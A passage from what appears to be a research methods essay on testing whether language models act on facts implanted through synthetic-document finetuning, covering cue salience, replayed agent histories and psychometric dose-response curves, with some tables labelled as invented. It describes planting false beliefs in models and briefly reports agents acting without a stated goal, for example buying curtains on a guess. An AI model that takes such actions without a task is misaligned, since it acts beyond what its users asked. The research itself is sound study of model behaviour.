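| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

The models were more likely to act when the situation suggested a next step. An agent holding a phone in front of a closed safe, for example, has an obvious reason to open it. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7 percent of responses in such household situations, compared with 28.9 percent when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

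Some models recognized the problem but acted anyway. DeepSeek acknowledged that the user's requirements were missing in 920 of the 960 responses in which it acted in the shop, according to a GPT-5.4 judge. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that it had no stated goal, reasoned that it must have picked grey curtains for a reason, and bought them.

That reasoning has some basis. Whoever chose the earlier actions could see the real task, so the history is evidence of what the user wanted. A model that acts without a task description therefore would not necessarily ignore one it was given.

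A second experiment avoids this objection by giving the model a complete new task that makes the recorded next action wrong. Liu and colleagues finetuned open-weight models on recorded agent runs, and in most settings the models repeated the recorded action more often as training went on. The models' attention to each token of the task description declined overall, while their attention to the current observation rose. Training on examples that begin by restating the task did not prevent the problem. For example, one model trained this way correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

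These results all concern information in the prompt, and the replacement experiment used fairly small models. If agents can neglect the task itself, they could plausibly also neglect a fact in their weights when the only cue for it is a release note, but the results don't show this. The low recall in Agentic Coding could instead be because the synthetic documents look nothing like an agent's record of tool calls.

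The study suggests a way to test the lock-in hypothesis without changing the environment's size. In one version of the running example, the file the agent has just opened contains an empty function named `get_active_customers`, so the next step is obvious. In the other, the agent has to decide which of two files should hold the function. Both versions have the same notes, number of steps and total length. If agents lock in on obvious next steps, the contrastive gap should be smaller in the first version.

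Another possible test is to pause the agent just before it writes the function and ask how many steps it has taken. If the agent fails to recall the Act only because it never stops to think, this irrelevant interruption might help. Asking it to list any rules that apply would probably help more, but that also prompts recall, so an improvement wouldn't show that the pause itself mattered.

### Adding inert files

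The simplest way to enlarge the workspace without adding work is to add files unrelated to the task, such as a folder of old seating plans. The experimenter could compare workspaces with 10, 100 and 1,000 such files. The release notes would appear in the first tool result so that every agent sees the cue. The function, tests and tools would stay the same.

If the agent never opens the seating plans, it sees only their names in the list of files. A thousand names might come to 10,000 tokens, far fewer than the contents. The experimenter can have a tool print the contents as well, but then the agent has to read long, pointless output that few real tools would produce. Either way, each environment size needs its own stated-fact control.

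This design leaves out much of what makes large codebases difficult. In a real codebase, the agent has to search for the right file, work out which parts depend on each other and decide when it has read enough. Seating plans pose none of these problems, and a capable agent may learn from the folder's name that it can skip every plan. A flat result would show that the agent can ignore obvious clutter, but the agent might still forget the Act in a real codebase of the same size.

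### Branching a recorded run

Alternatively, the experimenter can start from a prepared record, as in the position experiment. The record stops when the agent is about to write the function, and the agent continues many times from edited copies of it. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they froze each recorded moment and changed only the task description. To study environment size, the experimenter would keep the task and the final observation fixed and edit what came before.

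In the example below, each branch differs from the one above it in a single respect. The results are invented.

| Branch | Between the release notes and the function | Contrastive gap | Loops with the fact stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 steps, 3,000 tokens | 1.6 | 91% |
| More tokens | 4 steps, 30,000 tokens | 1.5 | 90% |
| More steps | 20 steps, 30,000 tokens | 1.3 | 90% |
| Harder work | 20 steps, 30,000 tokens, with a difficult bug to fix | 0.7 | 89% |

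The largest drop comes with the difficult bug, even though the length and number of steps stay the same. When the requirement is stated, the agent still follows it almost every time, so the bug seems to reduce recall of the Act more than the ability to comply with it. The lock-in hypothesis predicts this pattern.

The difficulty has to be in the work that comes before the function, not in the function itself. If the function had complicated conditions, it would be easier to write as a loop, whatever the law requires. Both copies would then write loops, and the gap between them would shrink for a reason unrelated to recall.

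The order of the branches also matters. A hard bug may do little harm after 3,000 tokens and a great deal after 30,000, and this sequence wouldn't show the difference. Testing tokens, steps, difficulty and a competing goal in every combination of low and high takes 2⁴ = 16 branches for each trained copy. An experimenter who can't run that many should at least also test the hard bug in the short record.

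In another branch, the experimenter could give the agent the release notes and the current code in a new session, without the twenty steps. If the gap returned to 1.6, the drop would be due to the history rather than the state of the code. Du and colleagues found that a similar restart improved GPT-4o's results on a long-context test by up to 4 percent. The model recited the relevant evidence, then answered from a new prompt with that evidence just before the question.

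### What a replayed history leaves out

Branching makes the task less realistic, because the agent continues work it didn't do and may treat the record differently from its own memory of a run. It also excludes the effect of size on exploration that Zeng and colleagues observed. The record also needs to suit every trained copy. If the copy taught loops produced it, any loops in the earlier code would encourage more loops later. A no-belief model should therefore produce the record, and the earlier steps should contain no code that builds lists.

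Reasoning is harder to deal with. Liu and colleagues kept the earlier actions but removed the reasoning behind them, because it would have revealed the hidden task. In a cue experiment, removing the reasoning could also remove the effect under study. If a long series of thoughts about a bug keeps an agent focused on the bug, the agent might remember the Act once those thoughts are removed. Keeping another model's reasoning isn't ideal either, since TriggerBench found that models do better with replies they wrote themselves.

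A single record, like a single cue sentence, is only one case, however many times the experimenter continues it. Liu and colleagues used 400 moments, with no more than three from any one household or laboratory task. A study of environment size needs similar variety.

### The most realistic manipulation and the least clean

Environment size is the most important cue manipulation for predicting what agents will do at work, because real tasks combine long histories, many files and several goals. It is also the worst at isolating salience, because only some of its effects concern how noticeable the cue is. A larger environment can keep the agent from opening the notes, push the notes out of the prompt, take up the agent's reasoning with other things, give other goals more weight or make the function harder to write.

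Free runs in large environments are still worth doing if the experimenter reports them as a measure of how often agents use their trained knowledge in that setting. The branches that change only the number of tokens or steps come closest to supporting a claim about salience, and only if the agent follows the stated requirement equally often in each. The experimenter should report results for difficulty and competing goals separately, because an agent working on a hard bug may fail to recall the Act no matter how prominently the notes display its name.

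## Building and reading a dose-response curve

Comparing two cues shows whether the agent acts on its trained knowledge more often with one than with the other. It doesn't show how weak a cue can become before it stops working, or whether a stronger one would raise the rate further. To find out, the experimenter tests several graded levels of the cue and plots a dose-response curve, with the cue level on the horizontal axis and the rate of acting on the knowledge on the vertical axis. The curve's threshold is the cue level at which the rate is halfway through its rise. Its slope is how steeply the rate rises at that level, and its ceiling is the rate it approaches with the strongest cues.

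Suppose an experimenter presents the same sentence about the Digital Code Clarity Act in five ways, numbered from 1 (least noticeable) to 5 (most noticeable). The copy of the model being tested has been taught that the Act requires loops. At each level, the experimenter counts how often that copy writes a loop.

### The psychometric function

Perception researchers have a standard formula for such curves. They might show people a faint pattern at several contrasts and count how often they detect it. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I* (2001), explain how to fit this formula, the psychometric function, to the counts. A common version is

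p(x) = g + (1 − g − l) / (1 + exp(−b(x − a))).

| Symbol | Meaning for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| x | Level of the cue |
| p(x) | Share of runs in which the agent writes a loop at that level |
| g | Guess rate: the share of loops when the cue has no effect |
| l | Lapse rate: the share of runs without a loop however strong the cue is, so the ceiling is 1 − l |
| a | Threshold: the level at which p is halfway between g and 1 − l |
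| b | Slope: how sharply p rises around the threshold |

With g = 0.05, l = 0.10, a = 3 and b = 1.5, the rate at level 2 is 0.05 + 0.85/(1 + exp(1.5)) = 0.205. The table gives the rates at the other levels and three more curves, each with one parameter changed.

| Level | Original curve | Lower salience (a = 4) | Harder task (l = 0.35) | Cue suggests loops by itself (g = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
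| 1 | 9% | 6% | 8% | 33% |
| 2 | 21% | 9% | 16% | 41% |
| 3 | 48% | 21% | 35% | 60% |
| 4 | 74% | 48% | 54% | 79% |
| 5 | 86% | 74% | 62% | 87% |

Distracting notices that make every presentation less noticeable move the curve to the right, because the agent needs a higher level to reach the same rate. Making the action harder lowers the ceiling, because the agent fails more often even after it has recalled the requirement. Including a loop to copy in the file raises the floor, because the agent writes more loops even when it overlooks the Act.

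An experimenter who tested only levels 2 and 4 could hardly tell lower salience from a harder task, because the rate rises from 9 to 48 percent in one case and from 16 to 54 percent in the other. The difference appears with stronger cues. At a sixth level, the rates would be 86 and 64 percent.

The threshold a is 3 for both curves, but the agent writes loops half the time at level 3.1 on the original task and at level 3.7 on the harder one. An experimenter who used the 50 percent point as the threshold would therefore mistake the harder task's lower ceiling for a loss of salience.

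Leaving l out of the formula can also distort the slope. Wichmann and Hill give an example with six blocks of about 50 trials. In the block with the strongest stimulus, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks and guesses wrong on the last one. If the fit assumes that l is zero, this one error reduces the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560. An error is extremely unlikely on a curve that predicts near-perfect performance, so the fit flattens the whole curve to make the error more likely. When l can vary, the estimated slope is 1.062.

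Wichmann and Hill limit l to 0.06, because a person who lapses more often probably isn't doing the task properly. The experimenter shouldn't copy this limit, because a coding agent may ignore a law far more often. The stated-fact control gives a better limit. If the agent writes loops in 90 percent of runs when told the requirement, l is probably at least 0.10. The no-belief control gives an estimate of g, which helps because five levels provide little data for four parameters.

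### When one cause moves two parameters

Matching each parameter to a single cause requires three assumptions. The guess rate must be the same at every cue level, and the no-belief control can show whether it is. Stronger cues must never lower the rate at which the agent acts on its trained knowledge, because the formula can't describe a curve that turns down when the agent takes a conspicuous cue for a test. Difficulty must affect only what happens after recall.

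The last assumption will often be false. A hard bug that interferes with recall but not with writing the loop raises a and leaves l unchanged, just as lower salience would. If the bug also causes mistakes in the function itself, both parameters change.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers told models how confident they should be before answering a question. They modelled the chance of abstaining as a logistic function of that required confidence. In their equation, item difficulty shifts the point where a model is equally likely to answer or abstain, which moves the curve sideways. Abstaining is a different choice from following a law, but the example shows that difficulty need not change the curve's ceiling.

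Relevance can also affect more than one parameter. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) derives the curve from a model in which acquiring information takes effort. Raising the reward for a correct response steepens the slope and reduces lapses but leaves the threshold roughly unchanged. Similarly, a warning that the release will fail might make the coding agent read the notes more carefully and comply more often.

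An experimenter can therefore use the curve to suggest an explanation, but needs the controls to test it. To test an explanation involving the hard bug, the experimenter needs to run the stated-fact control both with and without the bug.

### What the levels measure

The horizontal axis is a harder problem because the numbers 1 to 5 only rank the presentations, and the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. On the original curve, both steps raise the rate by about 27 points. If people rated the noticeability of those three presentations as 3, 4 and 8 out of 10, the first step would be worth 27 points per unit and the second about 7. The slope therefore has no meaning until the experimenter measures noticeability separately. The threshold means only that the halfway point lies near the third presentation. The observed floor and ceiling do not depend on the spacing of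 the levels.

Yang and Wang (2026) had an unusually good measure of dose in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*. They gave 12 models engineering problems in which the load on a beam or the speed of a disk was a known percentage above or below the point of failure. Two independent solvers calculated that point, so the dose didn't depend on how any model responded. Yang and Wang fitted a curve with the same four kinds of parameter to the rate at which models rejected impossible designs.

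On one set of beams, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected none of the six designs that were 0.03 percent over the limit and all six that were 0.1 percent over, so its threshold lies between those doses. Three other models rejected nearly every design down to 0.01 percent, the smallest excess tested, which gives only an upper bound on their thresholds. Claude Opus 5 accepted 19 of 20 impossible beams, including some 10 or 30 percent over the limit, though it calculated the limit precisely when asked separately. A larger dose probably wouldn't have helped much, because the failure came after the calculation. When the data couldn't determine a parameter, Yang and Wang reported it as not estimable and relied on the raw counts.

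All the information in those problems was in the prompt. A cue about trained knowledge has no comparable physical scale, so the experimenter has to choose among imperfect measures.

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Number of competing notices, or tokens before the function | Equal steps may have very unequal effects |
| Overlap score | Share of the cue's words that appear in the training documents | Stays the same when the sentence only moves |
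| Judges' rating | People or another model rate noticeability from 0 to 10 | Judges may notice different things from the agent |
| Unprompted mentions | Share of runs in which the agent brings up the sentence | Closely tied to the outcome, and misses silent use |

Counts suit experiments on distractors because they measure exactly what the experimenter changed. But the first few distractors may do more harm than later ones, so a curve plotted against their number shows the effect of distractors, not of noticeability. Overlap scores have the same limitation in experiments on wording.

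Judges can rate cues of different kinds, such as a header and a sentence in the notes, on a single scale, but their ratings depend on how the question is worded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two prompts with the same meaning led language-model judges to prefer different answers in 5 of 20 cases. Experimenters should use several judges and several wordings of the question, and check whether particular judges disagree about particular cues. *Skewed Score* (2025) provides statistical models for this kind of check on automated graders.

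Even a model's own rating may be a poor guide to how it responds. Slocum and colleagues tested whether SDF implanted false facts better when the original model found them more plausible. The model's plausibility rating from 1 to 10 was a fairly weak predictor. The probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions was a much better one, accounting for about 60 percent of the variation between facts on most of their tests (r² near 0.6).

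Mention rates come closest to measuring what the agent notices, but they can make the argument circular. Suppose the experimenter scores each presentation by how often the trained agent mentions the Act, then plots how often it writes loops against that score. An agent that has just written about the Act is likely to follow it, so the curve would rise even if the presentations had nothing else in common. Scoring the presentations by how often the agent writes loops would be worse, since the experimenter would be plotting the outcome against itself.

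The remedy is to measure the dose in separate runs, using a different outcome. The experimenter could give a no-belief copy of the model different tasks with the same release notes and count how often it mentions the sentence about the Act. This copy can't recall the requirement, so its mentions reflect noticing more than belief. The measure is still imperfect, because a trained copy may more easily notice a law it has read about.

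*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) shows the value of a separate check. The researchers added a signal for gratitude or for a lack of control to a model's activations at several strengths, then measured whether it had induced the intended state (a manipulation check). The result rose or fell consistently with the signal's strength. But compared with a written prompt, the strength labelled "Low" had a weaker effect for gratitude and a stronger one for lack of control, so the same label stood for quite different doses.

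### Runs, wordings and training runs

The standard error of a rate p from n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 runs and a rate of 48 percent, it is 5 percentage points, so a 95 percent interval extends about 10 points either way. A hundred runs are enough to distinguish levels 2 and 4 on the original curve, but not to detect a shift of a few points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends quantifying this uncertainty when evaluating language models.

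Repeated runs are necessary because a model's response varies even when the prompt stays the same. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) drew 100 samples from each of 12 models on each of 10 prompts. Between 10 and 34 percent of the variance came from repeated sampling of the same model. An experimenter who took only one sample per prompt could mistake this variation for an effect of the prompt.

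More runs can't make up for testing too few wordings. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how far an assertive user sways a model's answers, using three families of prompts. The effect was 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 percentage points for the three families. The average was 30.4, with an interval from 20.7 to 42.0 when the researchers resampled both questions and families. They caution that three families are too few to support conclusions about other wordings. In a separate test, one paraphrase cut how often Qwen3-8B chose the target answer from 70.8 to 4.2 percent.

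*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of how models that process images and text yield to pressure, used several wordings of each condition. Paraphrases of the same condition had a standard deviation of 0.45 in log-odds, and the spread between conditions was 2.1 times as large. Near a rate of 48 percent, 0.45 in log-odds is about 11 percentage points. If wordings of the sentence about the Act varied that much, the standard error at one level would be roughly as follows.

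| Wordings | Runs per wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 11 points |
| 10 | 10 | 6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5 points |

Where possible, every wording of the cue should appear at every level, so that its peculiarities affect all levels alike. This works when the levels differ in the cue's position or in the distractors, but not when they differ in explicitness, because the wording then defines the level. Each level of explicitness therefore needs its own set of sentences.

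The analysis should treat wordings as random effects, a sample from the many sentences the experimenter could have written. In the psychometric function, wording w and training run r would then have the threshold

a + u_w + v_r,

where u_w and v_r are deviations with an average of zero, and the analysis estimates how widely each varies. Pooling the wordings without this step makes the curve too shallow. If their thresholds have a standard deviation of one level, a true slope of 1.5 looks like about 1.1, because the average mixes curves that rise at different places.

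*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) used random effects to analyze 29,923 results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds (the software that lets a model work as an agent). According to its subtitle, adding tasks doesn't always make an evaluation reliable. Similarly, adding tasks to a cue experiment would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from using only one trained copy of the model.

Replicating the training requires separate finetuning runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies that differed only in the random seed, which affects, for example, the order of the training data. In the most extreme case, the score for harmful behaviour ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the differences between three seeds were larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe. The share of replies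 without the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 percent, while all three copies reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended. Some behaviours are therefore much more sensitive to the seed than others, and the experimenter can't know in advance how sensitive loop-writing is.

Such replication is rare because finetuning large models is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. But the documents are fairly cheap. Slocum and colleagues paid about 80 dollars for the 40,000 documents on each fact, so an experimenter could generate a new set for each replicate.

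With five levels, ten wordings, ten runs per wording and three replicates of both opposite-belief copies, the experiment needs 3,000 runs before controls. The runs should be in random order, because conditions outside the model can change. In Yang and Wang's study, Gemini 4 Argon gave no answer for 15 of the 20 impossible beams, in ten cases because it reached the time limit. If the experimenter ran each level on a different day, a slow server on one of those days could look like an effect of the cue.

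Runs without a usable result should be reported separately at each level. In the activation study, the researchers could parse only 72 percent of replies at the strongest dose for one state and 77 percent for the other. The results at those doses describe only the parseable replies, and discarding the rest could partly explain an apparent ceiling.

The best cue levels depend on what the experimenter wants to estimate. *ALINE* (2025) trains a system to choose the most informative next measurement. The system concentrated stimuli near the threshold when estimating the threshold and slope, but chose different stimuli when estimating the guess and lapse rates. An experimenter who wants the whole curve therefore needs several levels in the middle and at least one near each end. A small pilot can locate the middle, but the experimenter should then fix the levels, dose measure and analysis before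 the main runs. Adding levels only where the first results look disappointing would bias the curve.

### Comparing two models

Suppose two models read the same release notes, and model B acts on the Act less often than model A at level 3. Model B may need a stronger cue, or its maximum response may be lower. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) distinguishes these cases with two terms from pharmacology. Potency concerns how large a dose is needed to produce an effect, and efficacy concerns how large the effect can become. A single ratio of two responses can't separate potency from efficacy, so the experimenter has to compare the curves at several levels.

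The comparison should use the same notes, dose scale and tasks for both models. The experimenter can fit the two curves together, let all four parameters differ between the models, and report an interval for each difference. These intervals should account for variation between separately trained copies of the same model.

Even a clear shift in the threshold doesn't show that B notices cues less well, because B may have noticed the sentence just as often but learned the law less firmly, and so need a stronger reminder to recall what the Act requires. Højmark and colleagues considered a similar explanation for o3's growing response to the grader's preferences, that later checkpoints might be better at absorbing the synthetic documents. They concluded that neither this nor the other confounds they examined adequately explained the change.

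To test whether a difference in noticing explains the shift, the experimenter can measure how often copies of A and B without the belief mention the sentence. If the copies mention it equally often at every level, a difference in noticing is a less likely explanation. If B's copy mentions it less often, the experimenter can plot each model's curve against its copy's mention rates. Any shift that remains probably comes from the belief, provided that mentions track noticing equally well in both models.

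### Crossing cue level with belief training

A more informative design also varies the amount of belief training and tests every resulting copy of the model at every cue level. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents to see when belief emerged, and the same amounts would suit this experiment. Each copy would get a belief score from direct questions and tests of belief depth, both given without the release notes.

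In the invented results below, the thresholds are on a measured dose scale. Model B has two possible outcomes.

| Documents | Model A: belief score, threshold | Model B, weaker belief | Model B, weaker noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40%, 4.2 | 20%, 4.8 | 40%, 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 70%, 3.3 | 50%, 3.9 | 70%, 3.9 |
| 40,000 | 90%, 2.7 | 80%, 3.0 | 90%, 3.3 |

At 10,000 documents, B's threshold is 0.6 higher than A's in both outcomes. In the first, B's belief score is also 20 points lower, but that alone doesn't show whether weaker belief explains the higher threshold. Across A's other copies, the threshold falls by 0.03 for each extra point of belief, so a 20-point deficit should raise it by 0.6, which is the whole difference. In the second outcome, B has the same belief score as A but still needs a stronger cue, which suggests that B is worse at noticing the cue.

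A weak belief might lower the ceiling instead. If the trained model could recall the requirement in only half of runs, even an unmissable sentence could have little effect in the rest. In the crossed design, the ceiling would then rise with the number of documents, while the rate in the stated-fact control should stay roughly constant.

The number of documents affects more than belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that training on fewer documents also reduces the model's internal bias towards the implanted subject. A copy trained on 40,000 documents may therefore think of the Act more readily as well as believe in it more firmly. The design can still separate these two effects from noticing, because they come from training and not from the cue, but it can't separate them from each other. An experimenter should include a condition without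 any cue to see how often each copy brings up the Act anyway.

Repeating a smaller set of documents for the same number of training steps would remove differences in the length of training. Slocum and colleagues tried this with 2,000 distinct documents in place of 40,000. Belief in one of the egregious facts fell from 80 to 50 percent on open-ended questions, but belief in the more plausible facts fell only slightly. The Digital Code Clarity Act contradicts nothing the model has firmly learned, so the experimenter would probably have to reduce the total amount of training to produce a weaker belief in it.
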